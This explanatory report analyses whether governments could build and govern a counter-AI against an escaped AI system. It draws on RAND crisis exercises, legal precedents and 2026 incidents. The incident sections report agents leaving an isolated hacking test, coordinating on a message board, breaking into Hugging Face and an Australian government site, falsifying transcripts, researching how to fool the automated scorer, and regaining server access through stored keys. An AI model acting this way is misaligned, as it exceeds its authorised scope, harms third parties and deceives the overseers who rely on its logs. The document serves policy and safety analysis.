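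Alignment tests also depend on someone recognizing bad behavior. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, often refused to engage with the work, which could delay a project that depended on them. People can review a coding assistant's work and judge whether a mistake looks deliberate, but they might not be able to do this for a counter-AI whose methods they didn't understand. For example, they could confirm that a file was gone without knowing what else the counter-AI had changed.

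Even with perfect graders, testing would require a very large number of trials. If a hunter passed 1,000 independent trials without a serious error, testers could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, it could still make up to about 3,000 serious errors across a million machines. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million trials without a serious error.

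Those calculations assume that the hunter behaves in the field as it did in the trials. None of these experiments can establish that for a system able to overpower its operators, because the testers would have to give it a real chance to overpower them.

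## Crisis exercises and the real escapes of 2026

A counter-AI that passed every test would still be useless if nobody noticed the escape in time, or if governments misjudged what they were facing. RAND has run exercises on how American officials might handle such a crisis. In 2026, AI agents actually broke into outside computers, and records of those incidents show how long people took to notice and to identify who was responsible.

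### The "Robot Insurgency" exercises

Over two months starting in spring 2025, Smith and colleagues put four groups through the same imaginary crisis, and RAND published the results that October. The participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is behind them. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

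In every run, players wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in every run also thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and wished diplomats had already set up a private channel to Beijing. At least some players in every run expected to need AI for cyberdefense and asked for plans to develop and deploy it quickly. A multinational counter-AI project would need all of these things, but the players didn't have any of them ready.

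Players also wanted to capture versions of the AI and study them, but many noted that the people who could do this mostly work for private companies. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they might not have a safe way to organize a response. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread this far.

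The players' most serious problem was that the right response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw no way to do both. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first turn could spend the week threatening the country whose help it would need in the second.

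Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered. Building a tool to trace the attacking software would also make sense in every case, so governments could start on it at once. But a multinational project, such as a joint laboratory with China, might have to wait until they were confident that no partner had launched the attack.

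An exercise like this can show what experienced people ask for when a crisis surprises them and where their plans conflict, but not whether the plans would work. All the players represented the United States, so nobody played a Chinese official who might reject the offer of cooperation or suspect Washington of releasing the AI. After one simulated week, the organizers also told the players who was responsible, whereas a real investigation might take much longer or reach the wrong answer.

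All four groups faced nearly the same scenario, which makes their agreement less impressive. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, including everyone in the fourth group. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. Smith and colleagues present the results as needs worth investigating. They planned further runs in which players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, which could show whether attribution matters as much as the players thought.

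### How long OpenAI took to notice

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for ways to cheat on the test. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

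Signs of trouble had been appearing since May, according to the technical report that OpenAI published afterward:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 or thereabouts | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced this to a hacking test and advised that it could continue |
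| July 5 | After a server crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the server offline and resumed its hacking tests on July 7 |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face detected a break-in | It stopped the attack and announced it on July 16, without knowing the source |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began shutting down the tests |
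| July 20 | The two companies compared stolen credentials | OpenAI realized that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI staff noticed the agents misbehaving several times, but each time they treated it as a smaller problem than it was. The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn in early July that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

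Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarizes a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. On June 11, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model with access to the server where earlier agents had left messages. After OpenAI cleaned up that server in early July, agents running on the new model found another way to leave messages there within a few days. People had noticed the fault in May, but because of the delay it may have helped to shape a more capable model by July.

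Hugging Face responded faster, though it did not know whose agents were attacking it. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its first public statement that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity by the time the companies' teams connected. Hugging Face's defense may not be the only reason the attack ended, however. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons it could not determine, and that activity on the message board then declined.

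OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had stolen them. Both companies' investigations had also led to the same outside account. If OpenAI had not found and reported those files, Hugging Face might have kept looking for a human attacker.

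Containing the agents took longer than identifying them. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages. By July 23, staff had reported that everything using the same family of internal research models was shut down, but they later found one more version and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI missed that version for almost a week even though it owned the computers and knew which models to look for, advantages that governments would not have when searching other people's machines for hidden copies.

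The agents also left behind keys and code. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found these and used them to regain control of the server. Defenders trying to neutralize an escaped AI would therefore have to look for what it had stored as well as the AI itself. They might also have to doubt their own monitoring tools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

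The two companies ran most of the response themselves. Both hired outside security specialists, and Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI later let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine what its agents had done.

### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company already had language models sorting its security alerts, and a pattern among those alerts exposed the break-in. The company then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

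The investigators first tried leading commercial models. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. So the investigators switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its weights are public, so Hugging Face could run it on its own computers without a provider's filters. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

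In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Alex Stamos, an executive at the AI security company Corridor, blamed White House restrictions for making American models harder to use for defense. Hugging Face recommended choosing and checking a capable model before an attack, and being able to run it in-house, but said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

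That advice applies even more to a counter-AI project. A government could probably order a domestic company to supply a model without filters, but its foreign partners would need permission too, and all of them would want it within days. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted defenders only after the attack was over. Any partner can use an open model without permission, but the escaped AI could get the same model and practice deceiving it.

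GLM 5.2 only analyzed records that Hugging Face already had, on Hugging Face's own machines. It did not enter anyone else's computers or fight the attacking agents. The company closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The case is good evidence for the least ambitious kind of counter-AI, a tool that helps people investigate, but it is little evidence of whether an AI that hunts other AIs on its own would work.

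Even analysis has limits when the attacker can tamper with the evidence. METR's team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' work and used about $400,000 worth of free AI access to study them. It relied heavily on AI agents that it described as often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, the attacking agents had successfully falsified passages, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. An AI that changed those logs could mislead the investigators and any model helping them.

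### The break-in at an Australian government website

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced this in New York on September 23. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Investigators did not believe it had seen personal information, and the defense minister called the impact "relatively minor".

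The damage may have been small, but the warning came very late. Egypt Independent's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026), a CNN story, reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in in August, while checking its models' past activity, and informed Australia on September 10. It sent the notice to a public mailbox, and the responsible minister did not hear about it for another five days. The break-in had happened in June, so Australia got its first warning roughly 10 to 14 weeks later. Officials were still checking whether the agent had affected three other government systems.

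OpenAI said it had spent the time before notifying Australia confirming the facts and finding out what information the agent had seen. Waiting to do this is reasonable after a minor breach, but it would be disastrous if an AI were still spreading. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long".

Other cases also came to light late, or through outsiders. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Transluce, an AI research lab, found that agents had tried and failed to exploit several websites, including one that held a University of New Mexico photograph they were trying to retrieve.

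After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs and discovered that some of its most powerful models had broken into real systems, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. The review shows that a developer can miss such incidents when they happen and find them later, once it has a reason to search.

A multinational project could not begin until somebody told its members that an AI had escaped. In the Australian case, that warning depended on the developer searching its own records, deciding that what it found was serious and notifying the right person.

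### Were these agents "rogue"?

ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) called the agent in Australia "rogue", and other outlets used the word for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. There is a good case that these agents were just badly supervised software.

OpenAI had asked its models to hack, and had turned off safeguards to measure their full ability. It had trained one of the models to be unusually persistent. Some of the tasks it gave the agents were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In OpenAI's later experiments,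 giving models the instructions and software setup used in its products made them over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task.

Anthropic's case also fits this explanation. A misunderstanding with a testing partner, an ordinary human mistake, had left its test environment connected to the internet.

But poor supervision does not explain everything the agents did. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also researched how to change or delete records of their work to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI describes the behavior as misaligned. The agent in Australia got around blocks while looking up information about health spending, not while taking a hacking test.

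The agents were misaligned but fell well short of a full escape. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests once it understood the problem, so this was not loss of control under the strict definition.

If poor supervision was the main cause, developers should respond by isolating their tests properly, watching them more closely and acting on early warnings, none of which requires a counter-AI. The same explanation is also a reason to worry about a crash program, because its builders would have to repeat many of the conditions that led to the attack. They would take a persistent model that was good at hacking, remove its safeguards and give it a problem that might have no solution. OpenAI's staff missed what the early signs meant in May and June, even without a global emergency to deal with.

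The delays are also a problem whether the agents had gone rogue or were only following a badly designed task too far. Hugging Face had to defend its servers without knowing who was attacking, and Australia learned of its breach months late.

### Days to respond, months to build

OpenAI took 55 days from the first reported sighting of forbidden internet access to discover that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. That figure slightly overstates the delay, since the agents seen in May were not the ones that attacked in July. The delay was 23 days from the monitoring alert of June 27, and nine days from July 11, when the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. Shutting down the last known version of the models took another nine days.

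A new counter-AI could not have been ready in any of these periods. If governments had started a 100-day training run on July 20, it would have finished on October 28, and any serious safety testing would have come after that.

Delay before detection is especially harmful because engineers can't build a defense against an escape they don't know about, whereas they can build while negotiators argue. In the launch-timing model, a 55-day delay at the start would reduce the chance of success from 0.13 to 0.09 against the faster escaped AI, and from 0.35 to 0.32 against the slower one. A team already at work before the escape would avoid much of this loss.

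Finding out why the first AI failed could take longer still. METR has said a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. Investigators would have to establish whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The builders of a counter-AI would want those answers before adapting a related model, but they might have to start without them.

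These agents were also far weaker than the AI that an emergency project would be meant to defeat. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's own systems, and they had earlier crashed a server by overloading it, which alerted the people responsible for it. A more capable AI trying to stay hidden would probably avoid such mistakes, so detecting it could take longer. Better monitoring, which OpenAI has promised, might make up for some of the difference.

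The quickest useful responses relied on things that already existed. Hugging Face had its monitoring system and logs, and it could download and use GLM 5.2 without training a new model. Governments could similarly prepare by choosing models, arranging access to them and agreeing on whom to call. A months-long project would matter only if that first response failed and the escaped AI kept spreading. People contained the agents of 2026 before that point, so those incidents aren't evidence of how well such a project would work.

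## Who could authorize and govern the project

Hugging Face could let an AI search the company's logs without anyone else's permission, but governments that released a counter-AI would be sending it into computers they did not own, many of them abroad. They would also have to take over private companies' chips and models. No known law or treaty was written for such a project, so officials would have to rely on powers designed for wars, shortages and natural disasters.

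### What the UN Security Council could order

The Security Council has the broadest legal powers. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it decides what counts as a threat to international peace, and the threat need not come from a state. In September 2014, it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace and security, so it could presumably do the same for an escaped AI.

The Council could then issue orders that every UN member has promised to obey. Article 41 covers measures short of force, including interrupting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Under it, the Council could require governments to disconnect networks, close data centers or admit a counter-AI. Article 42 allows military force. The Council has no engineers or computers of its own, so it would have to authorize states to build and run the system, as it did in 1990 when it authorized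 a coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States). A permanent member can veto even a binding measure that targets its own territory. If the AI escaped from an American or Chinese company, that company's government could veto an order to open the company's data centers to inspectors.

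The Council can act very fast when its permanent members agree. It condemned the invasion of Kuwait the day it happened, and 17 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it ordered every state to freeze terrorists' money. But its first resolution on COVID-19 came 112 days after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention that organization. The same two governments could easily argue over who was to blame for an escaped AI.

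After a Security Council veto, the UN General Assembly can meet within 24 hours under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" procedure, but it can only recommend action. A large majority vote would make a coalition look more legitimate but would not give it a legal right to enter the networks of a country that refused.

### Self-defense against an attacker that is not a state

States don't need the UN Security Council's permission to defend themselves. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", without specifying who the attacker must be. After 2001, many governments accepted that a terrorist group could commit an armed attack. The International Court of Justice has been more cautious and, in a 2004 opinion, described the right in terms of one state attacking another. An escaped AI is neither a state nor a group of people, and no court has decided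 whether software acting on its own can commit an armed attack.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats a cyber operation as an armed attack only if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. An AI that had only copied itself and stolen some computing power would probably not meet this test, even though a counter-AI would have its best chance of success at that stage.

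Even after a devastating attack, copies of the AI might be running on computers belonging to hospitals and universities in countries that had attacked nobody. The United States and some other governments claim a right to use force in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with attackers on its territory, but many states have never accepted this claim.

### The plea of necessity

The legal argument that fits best is necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation in an emergency. As the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* describes it, the state must face a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect that interest and must not seriously harm other states' essential interests. Necessity suits an escaped AI because it does not require anyone to have done wrong, and a state can plead it before it knows who or what is responsible.

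The closest precedent is Britain's response to the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill. In March 1967, the Liberian-registered tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. Ten days later, after attempts to save the ship failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil. No government protested, and a 1969 treaty allowed coastal states to take such measures. But an escaped AI could be harder to locate than the tanker was, and a counter-AI, unlike the bombs, could spread beyond its target.

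Several conditions would cause trouble for a counter-AI project:

- **Other options.** The UN's International Law Commission, whose work on state responsibility courts often follow, says necessity is unavailable if a lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive one. A government that could still contain the AI by closing its own data centers would have a weak plea.
- **Blame.** A state cannot plead necessity if it made a substantial contribution to the emergency. The government that had encouraged the escaped AI's developer and waived safety rules might therefore lose the plea, although it might also have the best models for a counter-AI.
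- **Harm abroad.** If the counter-AI crashed another country's hospitals, the plea would probably fail. Even a successful plea can leave a state owing compensation.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also records disagreement among its experts about whether necessity could ever justify force. Deleting a program might not count as force, and governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer is always illegal. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law had no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, while France says an unauthorized intrusion can violate its sovereignty.

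Consent would avoid nearly all of these disputes, because a state can let others into its networks on whatever terms it likes. But settling those terms can be slow, as the PlugX operation showed.

### Commandeering chips, staff and weights

The United States would matter most as a supplier because many of the leading developers and data centers are there. Its main tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose powers Congress has to renew every few years. Under the act, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. The president could require a cloud provider to run the counter-AI's training before its customers' work, and the act would protect the provider from lawsuits over any contracts it broke as a result. The act can also shield rival companies from antitrust claims if they cooperate under a government-approved plan, which would help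 if the project needed OpenAI and Google to compare test results.

The act gives officials much less power over people. It exempts employment contracts, so they could order a company to train a model but not order an engineer to stay and work on it. An engineer who thought the counter-AI was dangerous could resign, and a few dozen resignations might hurt the project more than losing a data center.

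Officials could not simply seize the company either. The original act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Congress could grant new powers quickly, but it would have to know enough about the emergency to vote on them.

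The act's reach is least certain for model weights. Ordering a company to run its model for the government resembles an ordinary purchase of services, but ordering it to hand over the weights or retrain the model without safeguards goes further. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon instead labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which left the legal question open.

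The US government might not need to force AI companies to take part. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security reports that eight leading AI companies agreed in May to deploy their systems on the military's classified networks. A separate voluntary framework covers government review of frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected in September that the framework was still secret and involved priority access for the federal government. Both arrangements would let American officials start work sooner, but neither gives foreign partners any access.

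Other governments have their own emergency laws. British ministers can requisition property under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, but their regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. China's defense mobilization law allows the state to requisition civilian resources. Such powers work best when everything the government needs is inside its borders. In September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order within two months. A country that commandeered a multinational AI company could provoke a similar reaction from the states that supply the company's chips.

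### What governments had agreed by December 2026

On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but the accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. These measures might prevent an escape or reveal one sooner, but they concern each company's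 own systems.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to create a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The US government is unlikely to welcome this. At a summit in India in February, the US delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules,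 while President Xi Jinping urged the US and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China nevertheless announced two measures that are more useful in an emergency, a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and he expected them to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI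 cooperation and competition* (2026).

The players in RAND's exercises had wanted such a channel. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

None of these arrangements, as published or reported, provides for a joint emergency response, and two other American positions could hinder one. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. An autonomous counter-AI that attacked thousands of foreign machines might violate that understanding, unless both governments agreed that one human decision to release it was enough. The same week,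 the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese use of advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A joint project that gave Chinese engineers access to American compute might need an exemption.

### Proposals that governments could adapt

The most ambitious proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis described in 2023. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would fund it, share the benefits and enforce a ban on everyone else. If it already existed when an AI escaped, it would have the staff, secure computers and legal authority to build a counter-AI. However, Hausenloy and colleagues left aside whether a global ban was politically feasible. As the only permitted developer, MAGIC would also be the most likely source of an escaped AI, and its staff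 would then have to fix their own failure with nobody outside able to check them.

A CERN-style laboratory needs less agreement, because states could join without banning other AI development. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes different levels of membership, which could reduce the problem of openness. An inner group could handle the dangerous work while other members contributed money and received the results. Bengio's network of separate laboratories would also provide the outside checks that MAGIC lacks.

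Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes as its example the global satellite communications system that the United States and its partners agreed to own together in August 1964. Under the interim agreements, each partner's votes depended on its share of the investment. The American company Comsat began with 61 percent, but important decisions also needed votes from partners holding at least another 12.5 percent. The first satellite was in orbit less than eight months after the signing, partly because Comsat had already ordered it. The members took until 1971 to negotiate permanent terms, which limited any one of them to 40 percent of the vote.

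Intelsat is a better model for an emergency than CERN's slowly negotiated treaty. A coalition could start under the leadership of the country that owned most of the chips and promise a fairer division of power by a fixed date. The promise would have to be enforceable, because the leading country might have far less reason to share power once it had a working counter-AI. Intelsat also failed to attract its main rival, the Soviet Union, which set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

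The International Dialogues on AI Safety is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the Venice meeting in September 2024, participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao urged states to make emergency preparedness agreements. Under these agreements, national AI safety authorities would register models, report incidents, agree on warning signs that require action and make contingency plans. The statement does not mention a counter-AI, but a project to build one would need nearly all of these measures.

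Two months later, a US congressional commission on relations with China proposed almost the opposite. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, and recommended giving AI supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The program would be quick to redirect against an escaped AI. But its stated purpose was to win a race, so China would have little reason to believe that the US had suddenly changed the goal.

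### Why rivals might sabotage an exclusive project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, for instance by secretly degrading a training run or attacking a data center. Rivals have a reason to interfere whether or not the state keeps control of its AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would let the state threaten every other state. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

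The same reasoning applies to an exclusive counter-AI project, although an escaped AI changes the incentives. A rival would probably not sabotage the project while the escaped AI was clearly winning, because doing so might doom the rival too. The danger of sabotage would rise as the counter-AI began to succeed, which could be the worst time to lose it. The rival would then have less to fear from the escaped AI and more to fear from the counter-AI's owners.

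*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expresses doubt that threats of sabotage can keep the peace unless states can see what their rivals are doing. A counter-AI project would have to be kept secret from the escaped AI, and that secrecy would look much like a bid for dominance to states outside the project. If a training run failed, the project's developers might not know whether a rival, the escaped AI or their own mistake had caused it.

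Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centers more transparent, building them far from cities and telling rivals in advance how a state would escalate. A project could let foreign inspectors count its chips and measure its electricity use without seeing its code. The inspectors would learn how large the project was, but not what the system could do.

### One state, a coalition or a UN body

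No one has tried any of these forms for a counter-AI, so the comparison below is a judgment based on the laws and precedents above.

| | One state | Small coalition | UN-mandated body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | Days, if its companies cooperate | Days or weeks with a prior agreement, otherwise probably months | Days for a resolution if nobody vetoes it, probably months to staff a new body |
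| Compute and models | Probably enough only in the United States or China | More chips and several unrelated families of models | Only what members lend |
| Acceptance by rivals | Low, with the highest risk of sabotage | Depends on whether the main rivals are members | Highest, if the permanent members agree |
| Checks on misuse | National courts and legislators, who may know little | Partners who can inspect the system and refuse to release it | The most formal checks, but weak ones if a single member runs the machines |

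A small coalition looks most promising, mainly because its members could examine one another's work without waiting for every country to join. Including both the United States and China would reduce the risk of sabotage and cover most of the largest computing clusters, but they are the two governments least likely to show each other their best models. The two governments could instead build separate systems and agree not to attack each other's. That would be much easier to negotiate, though it would bring back some of the pressure to finish first.

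Governments could also combine the forms. A coalition could build the counter-AI while the Security Council worked on a resolution to let it into UN members' networks. If a veto blocked the resolution, the coalition could still operate in the countries that had consented.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates a peacetime US national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and harmful lock-in, where one group's power or values become permanent, and as low-risk only for misuse by outsiders. These ratings are its authors' judgments, and they compare the project with a coordinated halt, which would no longer be enough after an escape. They are still a reason for caution about giving one country control of an emergency project just because it can start soonest.

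### Acting first and asking later

The argument for acting without waiting for permission is that a government can apologize for an intrusion later, while delay could give the AI time to become unstoppable. In the launch-timing model, waiting three months to start work nearly halves the chance of success against a fast-growing AI. Waiting for every government to agree would let the slowest one set the pace, and a single veto could stop the project. Other states sometimes accept an act afterward, as they did with the *Torrey Canyon*. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's authorization. The Council rejected a Russian attempt to condemn the bombing, and in June it authorized an international presence in Kosovo. An independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate".

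Critics of acting first can answer that a counter-AI would need continuing help from the countries offended by that decision. It might need access to a country's networks for months, whereas bombers need access to its airspace for a few hours. A government that found an unknown program in its power grid might delete it and stop reporting sightings of the escaped AI. The Conficker Working Group needed help from more than 100 countries just to block web addresses.

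The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how a country's refusal to cooperate can delay an operation. The United States had planned to send its 4th Infantry Division through Turkey, but the Turkish parliament refused on March 1, in part because the Security Council had not authorized the war. Ships carrying the division's equipment had to sail to Kuwait instead, and the division arrived too late for most of the invasion. The United States still reached Baghdad, but a counter-AI could not simply go around a country that kept it out.

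Critch's objection to unilateral acts also applies here. If a state even planned to enter other states' networks without permission, those states would have a reason to build defenses against its counter-AI, and those defenses might later protect the escaped AI.

The case for acting before getting consent is therefore strongest for building the counter-AI and weakest for releasing it abroad. Releasing it without consent makes sense only if the escaped AI is about to become unstoppable and a refusal seems certain. Officials would be tempted to conclude too quickly that both conditions were met.

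### Who may launch it, and who can stop it

A coalition would have to decide how many members must approve a launch. Suppose seven governments judge the counter-AI independently. Each has a 90 percent chance of approving a sound system and a 40 percent chance of approving an unsound one. If all seven must agree, they release a sound system only 48 percent of the time and an unsound one almost never. If five approvals are enough, they release a sound system 97 percent of the time and an unsound one about 10 percent of the time. Real governments would look at many of the same tests, so a misleading test could fool all seven.

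Stopping the counter-AI should be easier than launching it, but letting any one member stop it permanently would be risky. If each of the seven members had a 5 percent chance per month of stopping it by mistake, there would be a 30 percent chance that at least one did so in the first month. The escaped AI could also concentrate on deceiving or blackmailing the weakest member. The coalition could let any member pause the system for a day or two and require several votes to extend the pause. Even a short pause would give the escaped AI some time to recover.

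Cryptography can enforce part of such a rule. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to divide a secret key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it. The person dividing the key chooses a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1 whose value at zero is the key, and gives each of the *n* people a different point on the curve. Any *k* points determine the curve, while *k* − 1 points give no information about the key. With seven governments and a threshold of five, a related method lets any five sign a command without ever putting the whole key together.

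The coalition could encrypt the stored weights this way and program each running copy of the counter-AI to shut down unless it received a newly signed permit every day. If the governments fell out or lost contact, the counter-AI would shut down by default. This is safer than a switch that someone must remember to use, but the escaped AI could shut down the counter-AI by blocking the permits. These measures also would not restrain a misaligned counter-AI that could rewrite its own code, or a government that had secretly copied the weights while they were unencrypted.

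### Keeping the owners from keeping the power

Nobody could prove that the last copy of the escaped AI was gone. The counter-AI's owners could therefore always claim they still needed it, and some would be sincere. Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. For example, American presidents have kept renewing the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979.

A fixed end date would put the burden of making the case on those who wanted to continue. The agreement could, for example, end the counter-AI's authority after 90 days without a confirmed sighting of the escaped AI, and in any case after a year, unless most members voted for a short extension. Inspectors from outside the project would have to confirm the sightings. Narrow detection tools could keep running afterward, because they are less dangerous than a system that can break into computers.

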